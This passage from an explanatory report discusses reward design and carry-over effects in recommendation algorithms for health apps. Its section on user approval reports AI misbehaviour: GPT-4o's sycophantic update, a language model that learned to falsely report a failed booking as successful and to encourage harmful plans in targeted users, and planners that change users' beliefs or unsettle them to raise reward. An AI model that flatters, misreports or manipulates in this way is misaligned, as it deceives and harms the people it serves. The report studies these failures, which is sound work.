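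Users who have formed the habit are a concern in LowSalt4Life 2. Suppose that in the first month a notification raises the chance that a shopper opens the app from 20% to 50%. After five months the shopper knows which brands to buy, and a notification raises the chance only from 8% to 10%. The benefit has fallen from 30 points to 2, so the algorithm sends fewer notifications. That is a good result for this shopper, but one who has given up on the diet would produce the same figures and also get fewer notifications, despite needing some other kind of help. Gonzalez and colleagues expected the reward to become less reliable late in the trial. They accepted that the algorithm might then send too few notifications, because too many would annoy people or lose their effect.

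Sensor readings are the best reward for detecting when a user enjoys a message but doesn't act on it. The exercise-message trial reported no step counts, but PEARL recorded both ratings and steps. Its participants rated messages about their ability to exercise highest (90% thumbs-up) and messages about their physical surroundings lowest (79%). The algorithm, which learned from steps, also sent more ability messages than random choice would have, so the same theme ranked highest by both measures. However, each user's recent ratings, which the algorithm received as context, were not among the features that Lee and colleagues found most important for its choices.

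### Noise and the length of the window

Suppose a message adds 200 steps on average and a user's daily step count typically varies by 2,000. To estimate the difference between this message and one with no effect to within 100 steps, the algorithm needs about 800 days of data on each. PEARL could use a reward this noisy only because it pooled data from thousands of people.

A shorter reward window reduces noise. If a user responds to a message at once or not at all, the entire effect falls in the next half hour, and the rest of the day adds only variation. If waking half-hours vary independently and by similar amounts, a day has about 32 times the variance of one half-hour, so the algorithm needs about 32 times as much data. This is a good argument for the 30-minute step count in HeartSteps and the 30-minute limit in LowSalt4Life 2.

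A half-hour window misses some effects and counts others that aren't real. If a message read at ten prompts a walk after dinner, that walk doesn't count toward the reward. But if the message gets a user who always walks at noon to go at ten instead, the walk counts in full, even though the message added no steps. A 24-hour window handles both cases correctly.

Long windows can also overlap. PEARL sent messages at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. If one went out at 3 p.m. on Monday and the next at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, the reward for Monday's message included nine hours of steps taken after Tuesday's. If Tuesday's message worked well, the algorithm gave part of the credit to Monday's.

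### Missing rewards

LogMe's students answered 8,162 notifications and missed 2,525 (24%). The app picked a suggestion only after the student had responded, so the missed notifications don't bias the comparison between suggestions. But the algorithm got no data from the times when students didn't respond, which were more common in the mornings and at weekends.

The problem is worse when answers go missing after the intervention, because the intervention can then affect who answers. In the made-up example below, the walk helps more often than the breathing exercise. People who are still upset after the exercise usually put their phones away, and people on a walk often don't look at their phones.

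| | Breathing exercise | Short walk |
|---|---|---|
| Really calmer after half an hour | 60% | 70% |
| Answer the question if calmer | 90% | 60% |
| Answer the question if not calmer | 30% | 60% |
| Score if the algorithm skips missing answers | 82% | 70% |
| Score if it counts missing answers as 0 | 54% | 42% |

Both ways of handling the missing answers rank the exercise first. No simple rule fixes this, because the correct adjustment depends on the mood of the people who did not answer.

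Sensor data can have gaps too. PEARL's analysts treated a day with fewer than 500 steps as one when the user probably wasn't wearing the tracker. If the algorithm used the step counts from those days, leaving the tracker on its charger would produce a reward near −1, the lowest possible, but dropping all of them would also exclude days when a depressed user never left the house.

Asking the user more often fills gaps in the reward data but tires the user. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm decides each day whether to send a survey. The reward is the user's commitment to being active, which the algorithm observes only if it sends the survey. On other days it estimates the commitment from signs such as how often the user walks without a prompt.

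The test used 42 simulated users, each based on a HeartSteps participant. Asking every day worked best when surveys did no harm. When surveys reduced later engagement, the best approach depended on the size of the reduction. In some settings never asking was best, and in others the algorithm that chose when to ask did clearly better than either fixed rule. Choosing when to ask helped most when the right suggestion depended strongly on how committed the user was. This suggests that an assistant should rely on sensors where it can and save its questions for days when the answer could change what it offers.

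### A predicted long-term outcome as the reward

A designer can combine several proxies into a forecast of the long-term outcome instead of choosing one. Susan Athey and three other economists proposed this in 2019 and called the forecast a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) defines it as the expected long-term outcome given a person's short-term outcomes and initial characteristics. Researchers estimate it from earlier users whose long-term outcomes they know, then use it to predict new users' long-term outcomes.

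Suppose the data from earlier users give this forecast:

fall in depression score = 3 × (share of evenings calm) + 0.5 × (active days per week)

If the breathing exercise raises the share of calm evenings by 0.10 and changes nothing else, it is worth 0.30 points. If the walk raises that share by 0.05 and adds 0.6 active days a week, it is worth 0.15 points for the calm evenings and 0.30 for the active days, or 0.45 in total. A reward based on calm evenings alone would favour the exercise.

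The forecast is valid under three assumptions:

- Nothing hidden influences both which intervention a person gets and how the person does. A bandit that chooses at random with known probabilities meets this condition.
- Once the short-term outcomes and starting characteristics are known, knowing which intervention the person got adds nothing to the forecast. This fails if the walk reminders also make people feel nagged and no short-term measure picks that up.
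- The short-term outcomes predict the long-term one equally well in the old data and the new. This may fail if the earlier users walked because they felt like it and the new ones walk because a phone told them to.

Hidden differences between the earlier users also bias the forecast. Suppose that in the old data, each extra 1,000 daily steps goes with a depression score 2 points lower, but 1.5 of those points exist only because healthier people walk more. A message that adds 1,000 steps then appears to lower the score by 2 points when the true effect is 0.5. If the message also annoys people enough to worsen their scores by 0.8 points, they end up 0.3 points worse off even though the index forecasts a 2-point improvement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this kind of confounding inflates the forecast. It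 also describes the extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

Companies have tested the method against real long-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. Using the first month of data, the index produced effect estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined tests at Netflix and concluded that short tests judged by the index are the better choice because the company can run more of them, even though each long test is more reliable.

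These results are encouraging, but they concern revenue and subscriptions, for which companies have large amounts of historical data. An index also needs time to become accurate. Waiting a month for data is acceptable when choosing a programme for a user, but far too slow when choosing between a walk and an exercise five times a day. A health app could still use the index to decide how much weight to give calm evenings and active days in a reward it can measure sooner.

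### User approval as the reward

Conversational AI assistants have an easier source of rewards, because users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies use these ratings to train language models. This training changes the model instead of choosing from a list, so it isn't a bandit. But it has the same weakness, because it usually rewards one reply at a time and ignores what happens to the user later.

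#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

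In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

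Adding a useful signal to the reward can change which reply scores highest. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but if approval makes up 40% of the total, it gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval's weight is above one third.

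The checks before the release used much the same information as the reward. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user data. OpenAI's account, which it calls an early assessment, doesn't establish how much of the change came from the ratings, because several things changed at once.

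#### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings by training a small language model on them. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training, and other language models played the users who rated it. In one scenario, the user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users of a therapy chatbot describe a temptation, such as drug use, and reward the chatbot for supporting it, so the model learned to encourage them.

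Most real users would not reward that, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them (the context, in bandit terms). It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If ratings run from 0 to 1, this behaviour can raise the average by at most 0.02, so a company tracking average satisfaction would see a slight improvement. The models trained this way also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

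The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy scenario, although it improved the model's scores on those standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip.

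The experiment shows that a small group of users is enough to produce this if the context identifies them. It can't show how often real ratings would produce it, because the users were simulated, the model was small, and the researchers say that some of the scenarios are unrealistic.

#### What real ratings reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left value judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, which a rating given at the time could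 not capture. The ratings comparison is observational, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the AI.

Evidence from Meta is less bleak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three large datasets in which people chose between replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

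Some cases are more worrying than the average. When the user made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, but −2.3 points in the dataset whose raters were recruited from five countries to capture diverse values. So approval doesn't always reward flattery, but it can reward it strongly when people judge replies to their own questions. The same study found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A health assistant with a detailed profile of its user could have the same problem.

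Meta's developers also reported problems with ratings when they trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). People often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on ratings learns to give long answers instead of asking. People also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying thank you and good night, which rewards flattery. The developers used predicted ratings only to help select training examples, instead of training on them directly.

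### Making a reward safer

Combining several outcomes helps when their weaknesses differ. Step counts can correct for a message that is pleasant but doesn't get people walking, and a mood question can correct for one that gets them walking but makes them miserable. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes how technology companies use a single "overall evaluation criterion", often built from several short-term measures, to judge whether a change succeeded. But in a weighted sum, a high score on one outcome can make up for a low score on another, which is how the flattering reply earned the higher reward in the example above.

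A limit prevents high user approval from making up for a low score on the main signal. If replies must score at least 0.75 on that signal before approval counts, the honest reply wins however much users like the flattering one. A health app could stop offering any message that lowers reported mood or makes more people switch off notifications, even if it increases steps. Oralytics uses a penalty instead of a limit for prompts that may wear the user out.

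Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize a proxy. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat earlier replies 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal data. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now keep the win rate from the user-traffic model below 65% and treat a gap between the two rates as a warning. Engagement recovered in later versions. These checks protect engagement, but a company can increase engagement without making its users better off.

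The most direct way to check a reward is to test it against the distal outcome in a randomised comparison. Without randomisation, users who earn high rewards may do better simply because motivated people both open the app and stick to the diet. The test compares users whose messages are chosen by the learning algorithm with users whose messages are chosen by a simpler rule, to see whether the group with the higher reward also has the better distal outcome. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people per group. Gonzalez and colleagues plan to examine their proxy when LowSalt4Life 2 ends, which is too late for that trial's participants but can help to choose the reward for the next trial.

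## When one offer changes how the user responds to the next

A bandit credits each offer only with the reward that follows it, however well designers choose that reward. That is enough for a slot machine, whose payouts don't depend on earlier plays, but one reminder to brush may make a person less likely to respond to the next. Because of such carry-over effects, a prompt that works every time it is sent can still do harm by making later prompts less effective.

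### A prompt that helps now and costs more later

Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds to the next brushing session but irritates the user, which takes 2 seconds off each of the seven sessions after that. Those seven sessions lose 14 seconds, so each prompt reduces total brushing time by 4 seconds.

A bandit compares sessions with a prompt to sessions without one. If it sends prompts by coin toss, both groups have had the same number of earlier prompts on average, so it correctly estimates that a prompt adds 10 seconds to that session. It then sends a prompt every time. A user who would brush for 70 seconds without any prompts now brushes for 80 seconds in the first session, 78 in the second, and 66 from the eighth onwards. Over 140 sessions, the user brushes 504 seconds less in total than they would have without prompts.

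More data would not help, because the algorithm's estimate of the immediate effect is already correct. Its regret is also zero if researchers score each choice separately, because in every session a prompt has a better immediate effect than no prompt on a user who is already irritated.

An algorithm that planned over all 140 sessions would avoid this loss, but it would also send prompts in the last five. A prompt in the final session adds 10 seconds of brushing, and the reduction it causes in later sessions comes after the trial has ended. The user keeps brushing after the trial, so they still lose 4 seconds overall for each of these prompts.

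### Why a message stops working

A weaker response to messages can have several causes, which call for different reactions.

- The user changes on their own. They form the habit, fall ill or lose interest in a new gadget, and would have done so without any messages.
- The user habituates. A repeated message has less and less effect, but some of the effect returns after a pause.
- The messages become a burden. Annoyance spreads from one message to the whole app, and the user may switch off notifications or delete the app, after which a pause restores nothing.

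The made-up figures below show three users who all brushed for 60 seconds without a prompt and 70 with one in the first week.

| What happened by week 8 | Without a prompt | With a prompt | Benefit after a two-week pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed the habit unaided | 80 s | 81 s | 1 s |
| Habituated to prompts | 60 s | 62 s | 9 s |
| Found the prompts a burden | 50 s | 51 s | Unknown, because the user deleted the app |

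Prompts now have almost no benefit for any of the three users, so a bandit would send each of them fewer. This is fine for the first user. The second needs a pause or a different message, and the third needed fewer prompts from the start.

Only variation in the number of recent messages can separate these causes of a shrinking effect, and a randomised trial produces some of that variation by chance. In the first HeartSteps trial, the effect of suggestions shrank over the weeks. Liao and colleagues also found that when people had recently received more suggestions, new ones appeared to have a smaller immediate effect and later step counts appeared to be lower. Bad timing can also look like weariness with messages. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* reports that in the Oralytics trial, when a prompt and a brushing session fell in the same half of the day, the brushing came first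 47.6% of the time, so the prompt was too late to affect that session.

### Counting recent messages

The simplest remedy is to add the number of recent messages to the context. HeartSteps does this with a running total, the dose, which it updates at each decision point:

new dose = 0.95 × old dose + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision point

The dose includes the separate messages, about one a day, that prompt the user to break up a period of sitting. A suggestion loses half its weight in about 14 decision points, or just under three days. A user who received a suggestion at every decision point would approach a dose of 20.

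Including the dose in the benefit formula lets the algorithm learn that suggestions help less after a week with many of them, but this only partly solves the problem. It changes nothing in the brushing example, because a prompt adds 10 seconds whatever the dose, and the harm appears in the baseline. Even where the benefit does shrink with the dose, an algorithm that considers only the next reward keeps sending messages until the next one has almost no benefit.

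HeartSteps deals with this through its threshold for sending, which the algorithm calculates each night as follows:

1. It treats the user's future contexts as random draws from the past ones, unaffected by any message. Only the dose depends on what the app sends.
2. For each level of the dose, it estimates the total future reward after sending a suggestion and after sending none, discounting later rewards by γ.
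3. The difference between the two totals is the threshold for that dose, after some averaging with a value from the first trial.

The averaging and the crude model of the future keep the estimate from swinging with one user's noisy data. To choose γ, Liao and colleagues simulated users from the first trial's records in three rounds, holding back a different third of the participants for testing each time. The best value was 0.9 in every round, well above the 0 that a plain bandit uses. The best weight on the user's own data, relative to the first trial's, ranged from 0.1 to 0.75, so the simulations were little help in choosing it.

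The choice of γ can determine whether the algorithm sends prompts. In the brushing example, γ = 0.9 gives a threshold of 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) = 9.4 seconds, slightly below the benefit of 10, so the algorithm would still send every prompt. At γ = 0.92, the threshold is 10.2 seconds and the algorithm would stop sending them.

In the pilot, the threshold reacted too slowly for one participant, whose average step count after decision points had risen from 344 to 575. This person's response to suggestions began to fall around 10 July, but the probability of sending one did not drop much until 16 July, about 30 decision points later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the method needed improvement.

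### Charging the algorithm for each message

Oralytics puts the cost of a message into the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, objected that the HeartSteps threshold depends only on past messages and ignores how well the user has been doing. Their reward is

R = Q − C

where Q is the quality of the brushing session and C is the cost of a prompt. The quality is

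Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the time spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to over-brush. The team considered scoring how evenly people brushed all parts of the mouth, but the toothbrush had recorded this in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot.

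The cost depends on two averages over the last 14 decision points, which is a week. One is the average of Q, or recent brushing. The other is the share of those decision points at which the algorithm sent a prompt. Both give more weight to recent sessions, from about 11% for the latest down to 4% for the oldest, because each weight is 13/14 of the one after it. If the algorithm sends no prompt, C is 0. If it sends one, C is the sum of two terms:

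- ξ₁, if recent brushing is above 111 seconds and the recent share of prompts is above 0.5
- ξ₂, if the recent share of prompts is above 0.8, however well the person brushes

The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with times over 120 seconds counted as 120. The team's experts chose 0.5 and 0.8 in the belief that people who brush well get annoyed sooner. Trella and colleagues planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100, which gives these costs for one more prompt:

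| Recent share of prompts | Recent brushing 70 s | Recent brushing 120 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 |

After a week without prompts, six in a row take the recent share of prompts above 0.5, and ten in a row take it above 0.8. A penalty of 100 seconds is far more than a prompt could plausibly add, so it is close to a ban. But the algorithm's formula for the benefit is linear in the recent share, so it learns a gradual slope instead of a sudden jump at 0.5.

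#### The link to full reinforcement learning

The cost does the job of a term in the Bellman equation, the basic equation of full reinforcement learning. According to that equation, the value of a choice is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the situation it leads to. Write Q₁ and Q₀ for the average brushing quality with and without a prompt, and V₁ and V₀ for the value of the next situation in each case. A planning algorithm sends a prompt if

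Q₁ + γV₁ > Q₀ + γV₀

which rearranges to

Q₁ − Q₀ > γ(V₀ − V₁)

The right-hand side is the future loss from sending a prompt. A plain bandit replaces it with zero. A bandit with the reward Q − C sends a prompt if Q₁ − C > Q₀, or

Q₁ − Q₀ > C

so C stands in for the future loss. HeartSteps estimates that loss every night, whereas the Oralytics team wrote it down in advance, which leaves the algorithm nothing extra to learn.

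This simple approach works only if the designers' guess is right. In the brushing example, a constant cost of 14 seconds would be exactly right. The Oralytics cost is zero until prompts have gone out at half of the recent decision points, so an algorithm using it would keep prompting even the best brushers about half the time and lose 4 seconds with each prompt. The design assumes that a moderate number of prompts does no lasting harm.

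#### What the simulations tested

Trella and colleagues had brushing records from 32 people in one study and 13 in another, none of whom had received prompts. Because they had no data on how people tire of prompts, they simulated users who habituate. Once a user's recent share of prompts crossed the thresholds, the effect of prompts fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its former size. If the share was back below the thresholds a week later, the full effect returned.

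In every setting, a reward with no cost term did worst. This is weak support for the design, because the simulated users tired at exactly the thresholds that trigger the cost. The simulations could help set the size of the cost but not its shape. They also showed that ξ₁ has no effect for the quarter of users who brush worst, because they rarely brush well enough to incur it.

The trial that followed sent prompts in 34.3% of time windows, so a typical participant stayed below the lower of the planned thresholds.

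### Arms that wear out and recover

Another approach is to let each arm's effect change with use. In a *rotting* bandit, an arm loses value each time the algorithm chooses it and never regains it. In a *recovering* bandit, an arm's value depends on how long ago the algorithm last chose it. ROGUE bandits, short for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy", cover both. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues introduced them in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) because restless bandits, the general model of arms that change state, are too hard to solve exactly for large problems.

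In a ROGUE bandit, each arm has a hidden state that moves by a fixed rule after every decision, one way if the algorithm chose the arm and another way if it did not. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds times its freshness, which starts at 1, never leaves the range from 0 to 1 and follows the rule

new freshness = 0.8 × old freshness + 0.2, minus 0.3 if the app sent the prompt

If the assistant sends the prompt every session, the gain is 10 seconds at first, then 7, 4.6, 2.7, 1.1 and finally zero. After one session without the prompt, the gain would recover to 2 seconds, and after four sessions to about 6. The table shows the long-run results of different schedules.

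| Schedule | Effect of each prompt | Gain per session |
|---|---|---|
| Every session | 0 s | 0 s |
| Whenever the prompt would add anything | 1.3 s on average | 0.9 s |
| Every second session | 3.3 s | 1.7 s |
| Every third session | 6.1 s | 2.0 s |
| Every fourth session | 7.4 s | 1.8 s |

The second row shows an algorithm that is given the prompt's exact freshness but optimizes only for the next session. It achieves less than half as much as prompting every third session, because it never lets the prompt recover. With several different messages, the loss would be smaller, since the algorithm could switch to a fresh one while another recovers.

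Mintz and colleagues adapted upper confidence bounds to this model and proved that their algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. In a simulation with data from a trial on physical activity and weight loss, it added roughly 1,000 steps a day compared with other bandit algorithms, a very large gain from choosing between messages. However, the simulated people followed the ROGUE model, so they habituated and recovered as the algorithm assumes. The algorithm also learns only each message's strength and initial freshness, and must be given the wearing and recovery rates, which nobody knows for a real user.

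Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, built a Thompson sampling version, because a micro-randomised trial needs random choices. In their model for many users, each message has the same strength for everyone, but its freshness differs from user to user. Their upper bound on regret grows with the number of choices to the power 3/4, so halving the bound on average loss per choice takes 16 times as many choices. On data from two micro-randomised trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the algorithm had lower regret than existing methods.

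### A model of the user's engagement

Freshness belongs to a message, but a tired user may ignore every message, including new ones. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, give the user a single changing state, engagement, which stands for the capacity to follow recommendations. They also separate two things that other models merge, being asked to do something and doing it:

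next engagement = a × engagement + b (if the app asked) + c (if the user did it) + noise

The chance that the user carries out the offered intervention rises with engagement along an S-shaped curve. Engagement affects what the user does, and what the user does affects engagement. Economists and statisticians call such a quantity endogenous, meaning that the system itself produces it.

Suppose asking a user to do a task lowers their engagement by 0.3 and doing the task raises it by 0.6. A user with a 62% chance of doing it gains 0.6 × 0.62 − 0.3 = 0.07 on average from being asked, while a user with a 38% chance loses 0.07. The same request therefore tends to make an engaged user more engaged and a weary user less so, with the break-even point at a 50% chance. A model that only counts messages would predict the same effect for both users.

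To get plausible numbers, Pulick and colleagues fitted the model to data from a trial in which 16 office workers received random prompts to stand up or take a brief walk, once an hour for up to four working weeks. In the fitted model, prompts lowered engagement, and prompts to walk lowered it more than prompts to stand. Following a prompt raised engagement, but people typically followed fewer than half of them. There was little data, and the estimates were uncertain.

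They then simulated 100 patients for 730 days. The algorithms could recommend one of the two tasks, send a motivating message that earned no reward but could raise engagement, or do nothing. The table gives each algorithm's average regret over the patients it served worst, on a scale where choosing at random scores about 1.

| Algorithm | Worst-served half | Worst-served 5% |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD, which learns the engagement model and plans with it | 0.13 | 0.30 |
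| Q-learning, which plans without a model | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Bandit that ignores the future | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Always the second task | 0.53 | 1.11 |

For some patients, up to about half in certain settings, planning made little difference, because one recommendation was best for them at nearly every level of engagement. The others gained a lot from an algorithm that sometimes gave up immediate reward to keep them engaged. Their gains grew with γ and with the strength of the motivating message.

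These results show what planning could achieve if the model were right. The simulated patients followed the same equations that UCB-BOLD uses, and the researchers did not test those equations against alternatives. They also applied hourly data to a daily programme without knowing whether engagement persists from day to day as it does from hour to hour. The algorithm needs an exact daily measure of engagement, probably from a questionnaire, which brings back the burden that Gao and colleagues tried to limit.

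### Why short records defeat full planning

Full reinforcement learning makes no such assumptions about how the user changes, so it has to learn this from the data. With eight possible situations and two arms, a complete model of the user contains 16 average rewards and 112 probabilities of moving from one situation to another, or 128 numbers to estimate. By comparison, one Oralytics participant supplied 140 decision points.

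Delayed effects are also harder to measure than immediate ones. In the brushing example, suppose that brushing times vary by 62 seconds from session to session, as they did in Oralytics, and that the algorithm sends prompts half the time. Showing that the immediate gain of 10 seconds is real, by the usual margin of two standard errors, then takes about 600 decision points, or four to five participants. Showing the net loss of 4 seconds takes about 31,000 decision points, or some 220 participants, because the effect is smaller and its measurement includes the noise of eight sessions.

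A planner that looks far ahead therefore learns slowly and unreliably from a short record. Liao and colleagues weigh this problem against a short-sighted algorithm's tendency to send too many messages, and their threshold is a compromise between the two. Trella and colleagues make a similar case, and add that a trial can't easily replace an algorithm that fails to update on time. They treat ignoring future effects as a guard against reading patterns into noise.

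Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each choice directly, without modelling how the user changes. When Pulick and colleagues cut their simulated programme from 730 days to 180, Q-learning fell further behind the other methods. Gao and colleagues kept their planner small by writing the long-run value as a linear formula with few weights, which they drew at random, as Thompson sampling does. An app with thousands of users could learn more by pooling their data, but a first trial with 70 people probably can't do better than a bandit with a sensible penalty on offers.

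### When planning means changing the user

Another reason to keep an algorithm short-sighted, even with unlimited data, is that one that plans over the user's future state can raise its reward by changing the user into someone who is easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. Influencing him therefore loses reward over one step, breaks even over two, and gains reward over three or more. A planner with a horizon of at least three steps will always convert Bob, although he did not want it.

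They also proved a general version for a simplified case in which the user can switch once, permanently, from one set of preferences to another. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead will cause the switch.

A health assistant could face the same incentive. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that calming her worries about health works better than reminding her of them, so that Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

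Judging the assistant by what Alice wanted at the start would bind her to a wish she may have good reasons to give up. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules for deciding whose preferences count, and found that every one either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits only doing nothing.

The risk of an algorithm changing the user depends on the reward. If the reward is steps or seconds of brushing, a change that increases it makes the user walk or brush more, which is what they signed up for. If the reward is a rating or a report of feeling calmer, the algorithm can increase it just as well by lowering the user's expectations.

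### Whether a bandit is safe from this

A bandit does not plan, but it may still learn to make offers that change how the user responds to later ones. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when it exists but the algorithm behaves as if it did not, and they test whether short-sighted algorithms keep such incentives hidden. In one test, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step, and the second does neither. A truly short-sighted algorithm should never choose the first action.

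An assistant might send a message that unsettles the user. This lowers the current rating but raises the next one, because a worried user is more grateful for attention.

#### Averages that mix different periods

One of the algorithms was Q-learning with γ = 0 and epsilon-greedy exploration, which amounts to a bandit that keeps a running average of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, it kept choosing the costly action 80 to 90% of the time.

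The cause is a false pattern in the averages. In the test, the reward starts at −0.5, rises by 1 if the assistant's previous action was to send an unsettling message, and falls by 0.5 if its current action is to send one. Suppose the assistant sends unsettling messages 95% of the time in one period and 5% of the time in another of equal length.

| Average reward after | Mostly unsettling messages | Mostly plain messages | Both periods together |
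|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettling message | −0.05 | −0.95 | −0.095 |
| Plain message | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.405 |

Within each period, the plain message is better by half a point. When the two periods are combined, the unsettling message looks better, because most unsettling messages followed other unsettling ones and so were credited with the delayed reward from those earlier messages. The algorithm therefore behaves as though it planned ahead, although no part of it does.

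This is the same error as crediting prompts with the extra steps that people take in the evening, and action-centring corrects it too. The previous message's contribution cancels out, and the estimate is −0.5 in both periods. HeartSteps and Oralytics both use action-centring. Krueger and colleagues did not test it, but the arithmetic shows that it stops the previous message from biasing the estimate.

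#### Selection among several algorithms

Action-centring does not help when something outside the bandit rewards long-term results. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of short-sighted learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Without this selection, the learners almost always ignored the delayed reward. With it, they often pursued the delayed reward, especially in large groups with frequent replacement, because learners that happened to do so scored higher and were less likely to be replaced.

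A company does much the same when it runs twenty versions of its assistant and keeps the highest-rated ones each month, even if every version is a plain bandit. So does a team that adjusts a prompt or a reward until monthly engagement goes up.

Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner gives up immediate reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive benefits. This nearly removed the behaviour in the simple tests, though with small groups and very frequent replacement, learners still gave up immediate reward up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected which kinds of reader stayed or left. There, selection among learners raised the accuracy of predicted clicks sooner, but also made readers'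 interests drift faster and further. The simulation included some drift by design, so the finding is only that selection increased it.

#### Influence that pays at once

A short horizon also fails when changing the user produces an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later. An algorithm that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead does not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

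The brushing example, where prompts irritate the user, has the same structure. Lowering γ to shorten the horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob but creates an incentive to irritate the user with too many brushing prompts, so no choice of γ avoids every kind of harm.

#### Planning for one known harm

HeartSteps and Oralytics get some of the benefit of planning without most of this risk, because both limit which future effects the algorithm considers. In the nightly HeartSteps calculation, a suggestion affects the user's future only through the dose. If a higher dose lowers later rewards, as in the first trial, the algorithm can gain from planning only by holding suggestions back. The Oralytics cost term is also designed to favor holding messages back. Neither algorithm can plan to change the user's tastes or expectations.

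The engagement model gives a planner more options, because the planner can send a message just to make the user more willing to comply. Designers who use this model have to decide whether that willingness benefits the user or only the app.

The narrower designs are safer but more limited. An algorithm that can predict only fatigue will never learn that two weeks of easy walks would prepare the user for longer ones.

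## Whether users do better than with random or fixed choices

In the first month of PEARL, the 60-day trial of exercise messages for Fitbit users, people whose messages a bandit chose took 676 more steps a day than in the month before the trial. The increase was 467 steps for people who got the same kinds of message picked at random, and 390 for people who got no messages. So about 390 of the 676 extra steps would have happened without messages, about 77 came from getting any messages at all, and about 209 came from letting the algorithm choose them, though each figure has a wide margin of error. Without the other two groups, the algorithm would have appeared to cause the whole increase.

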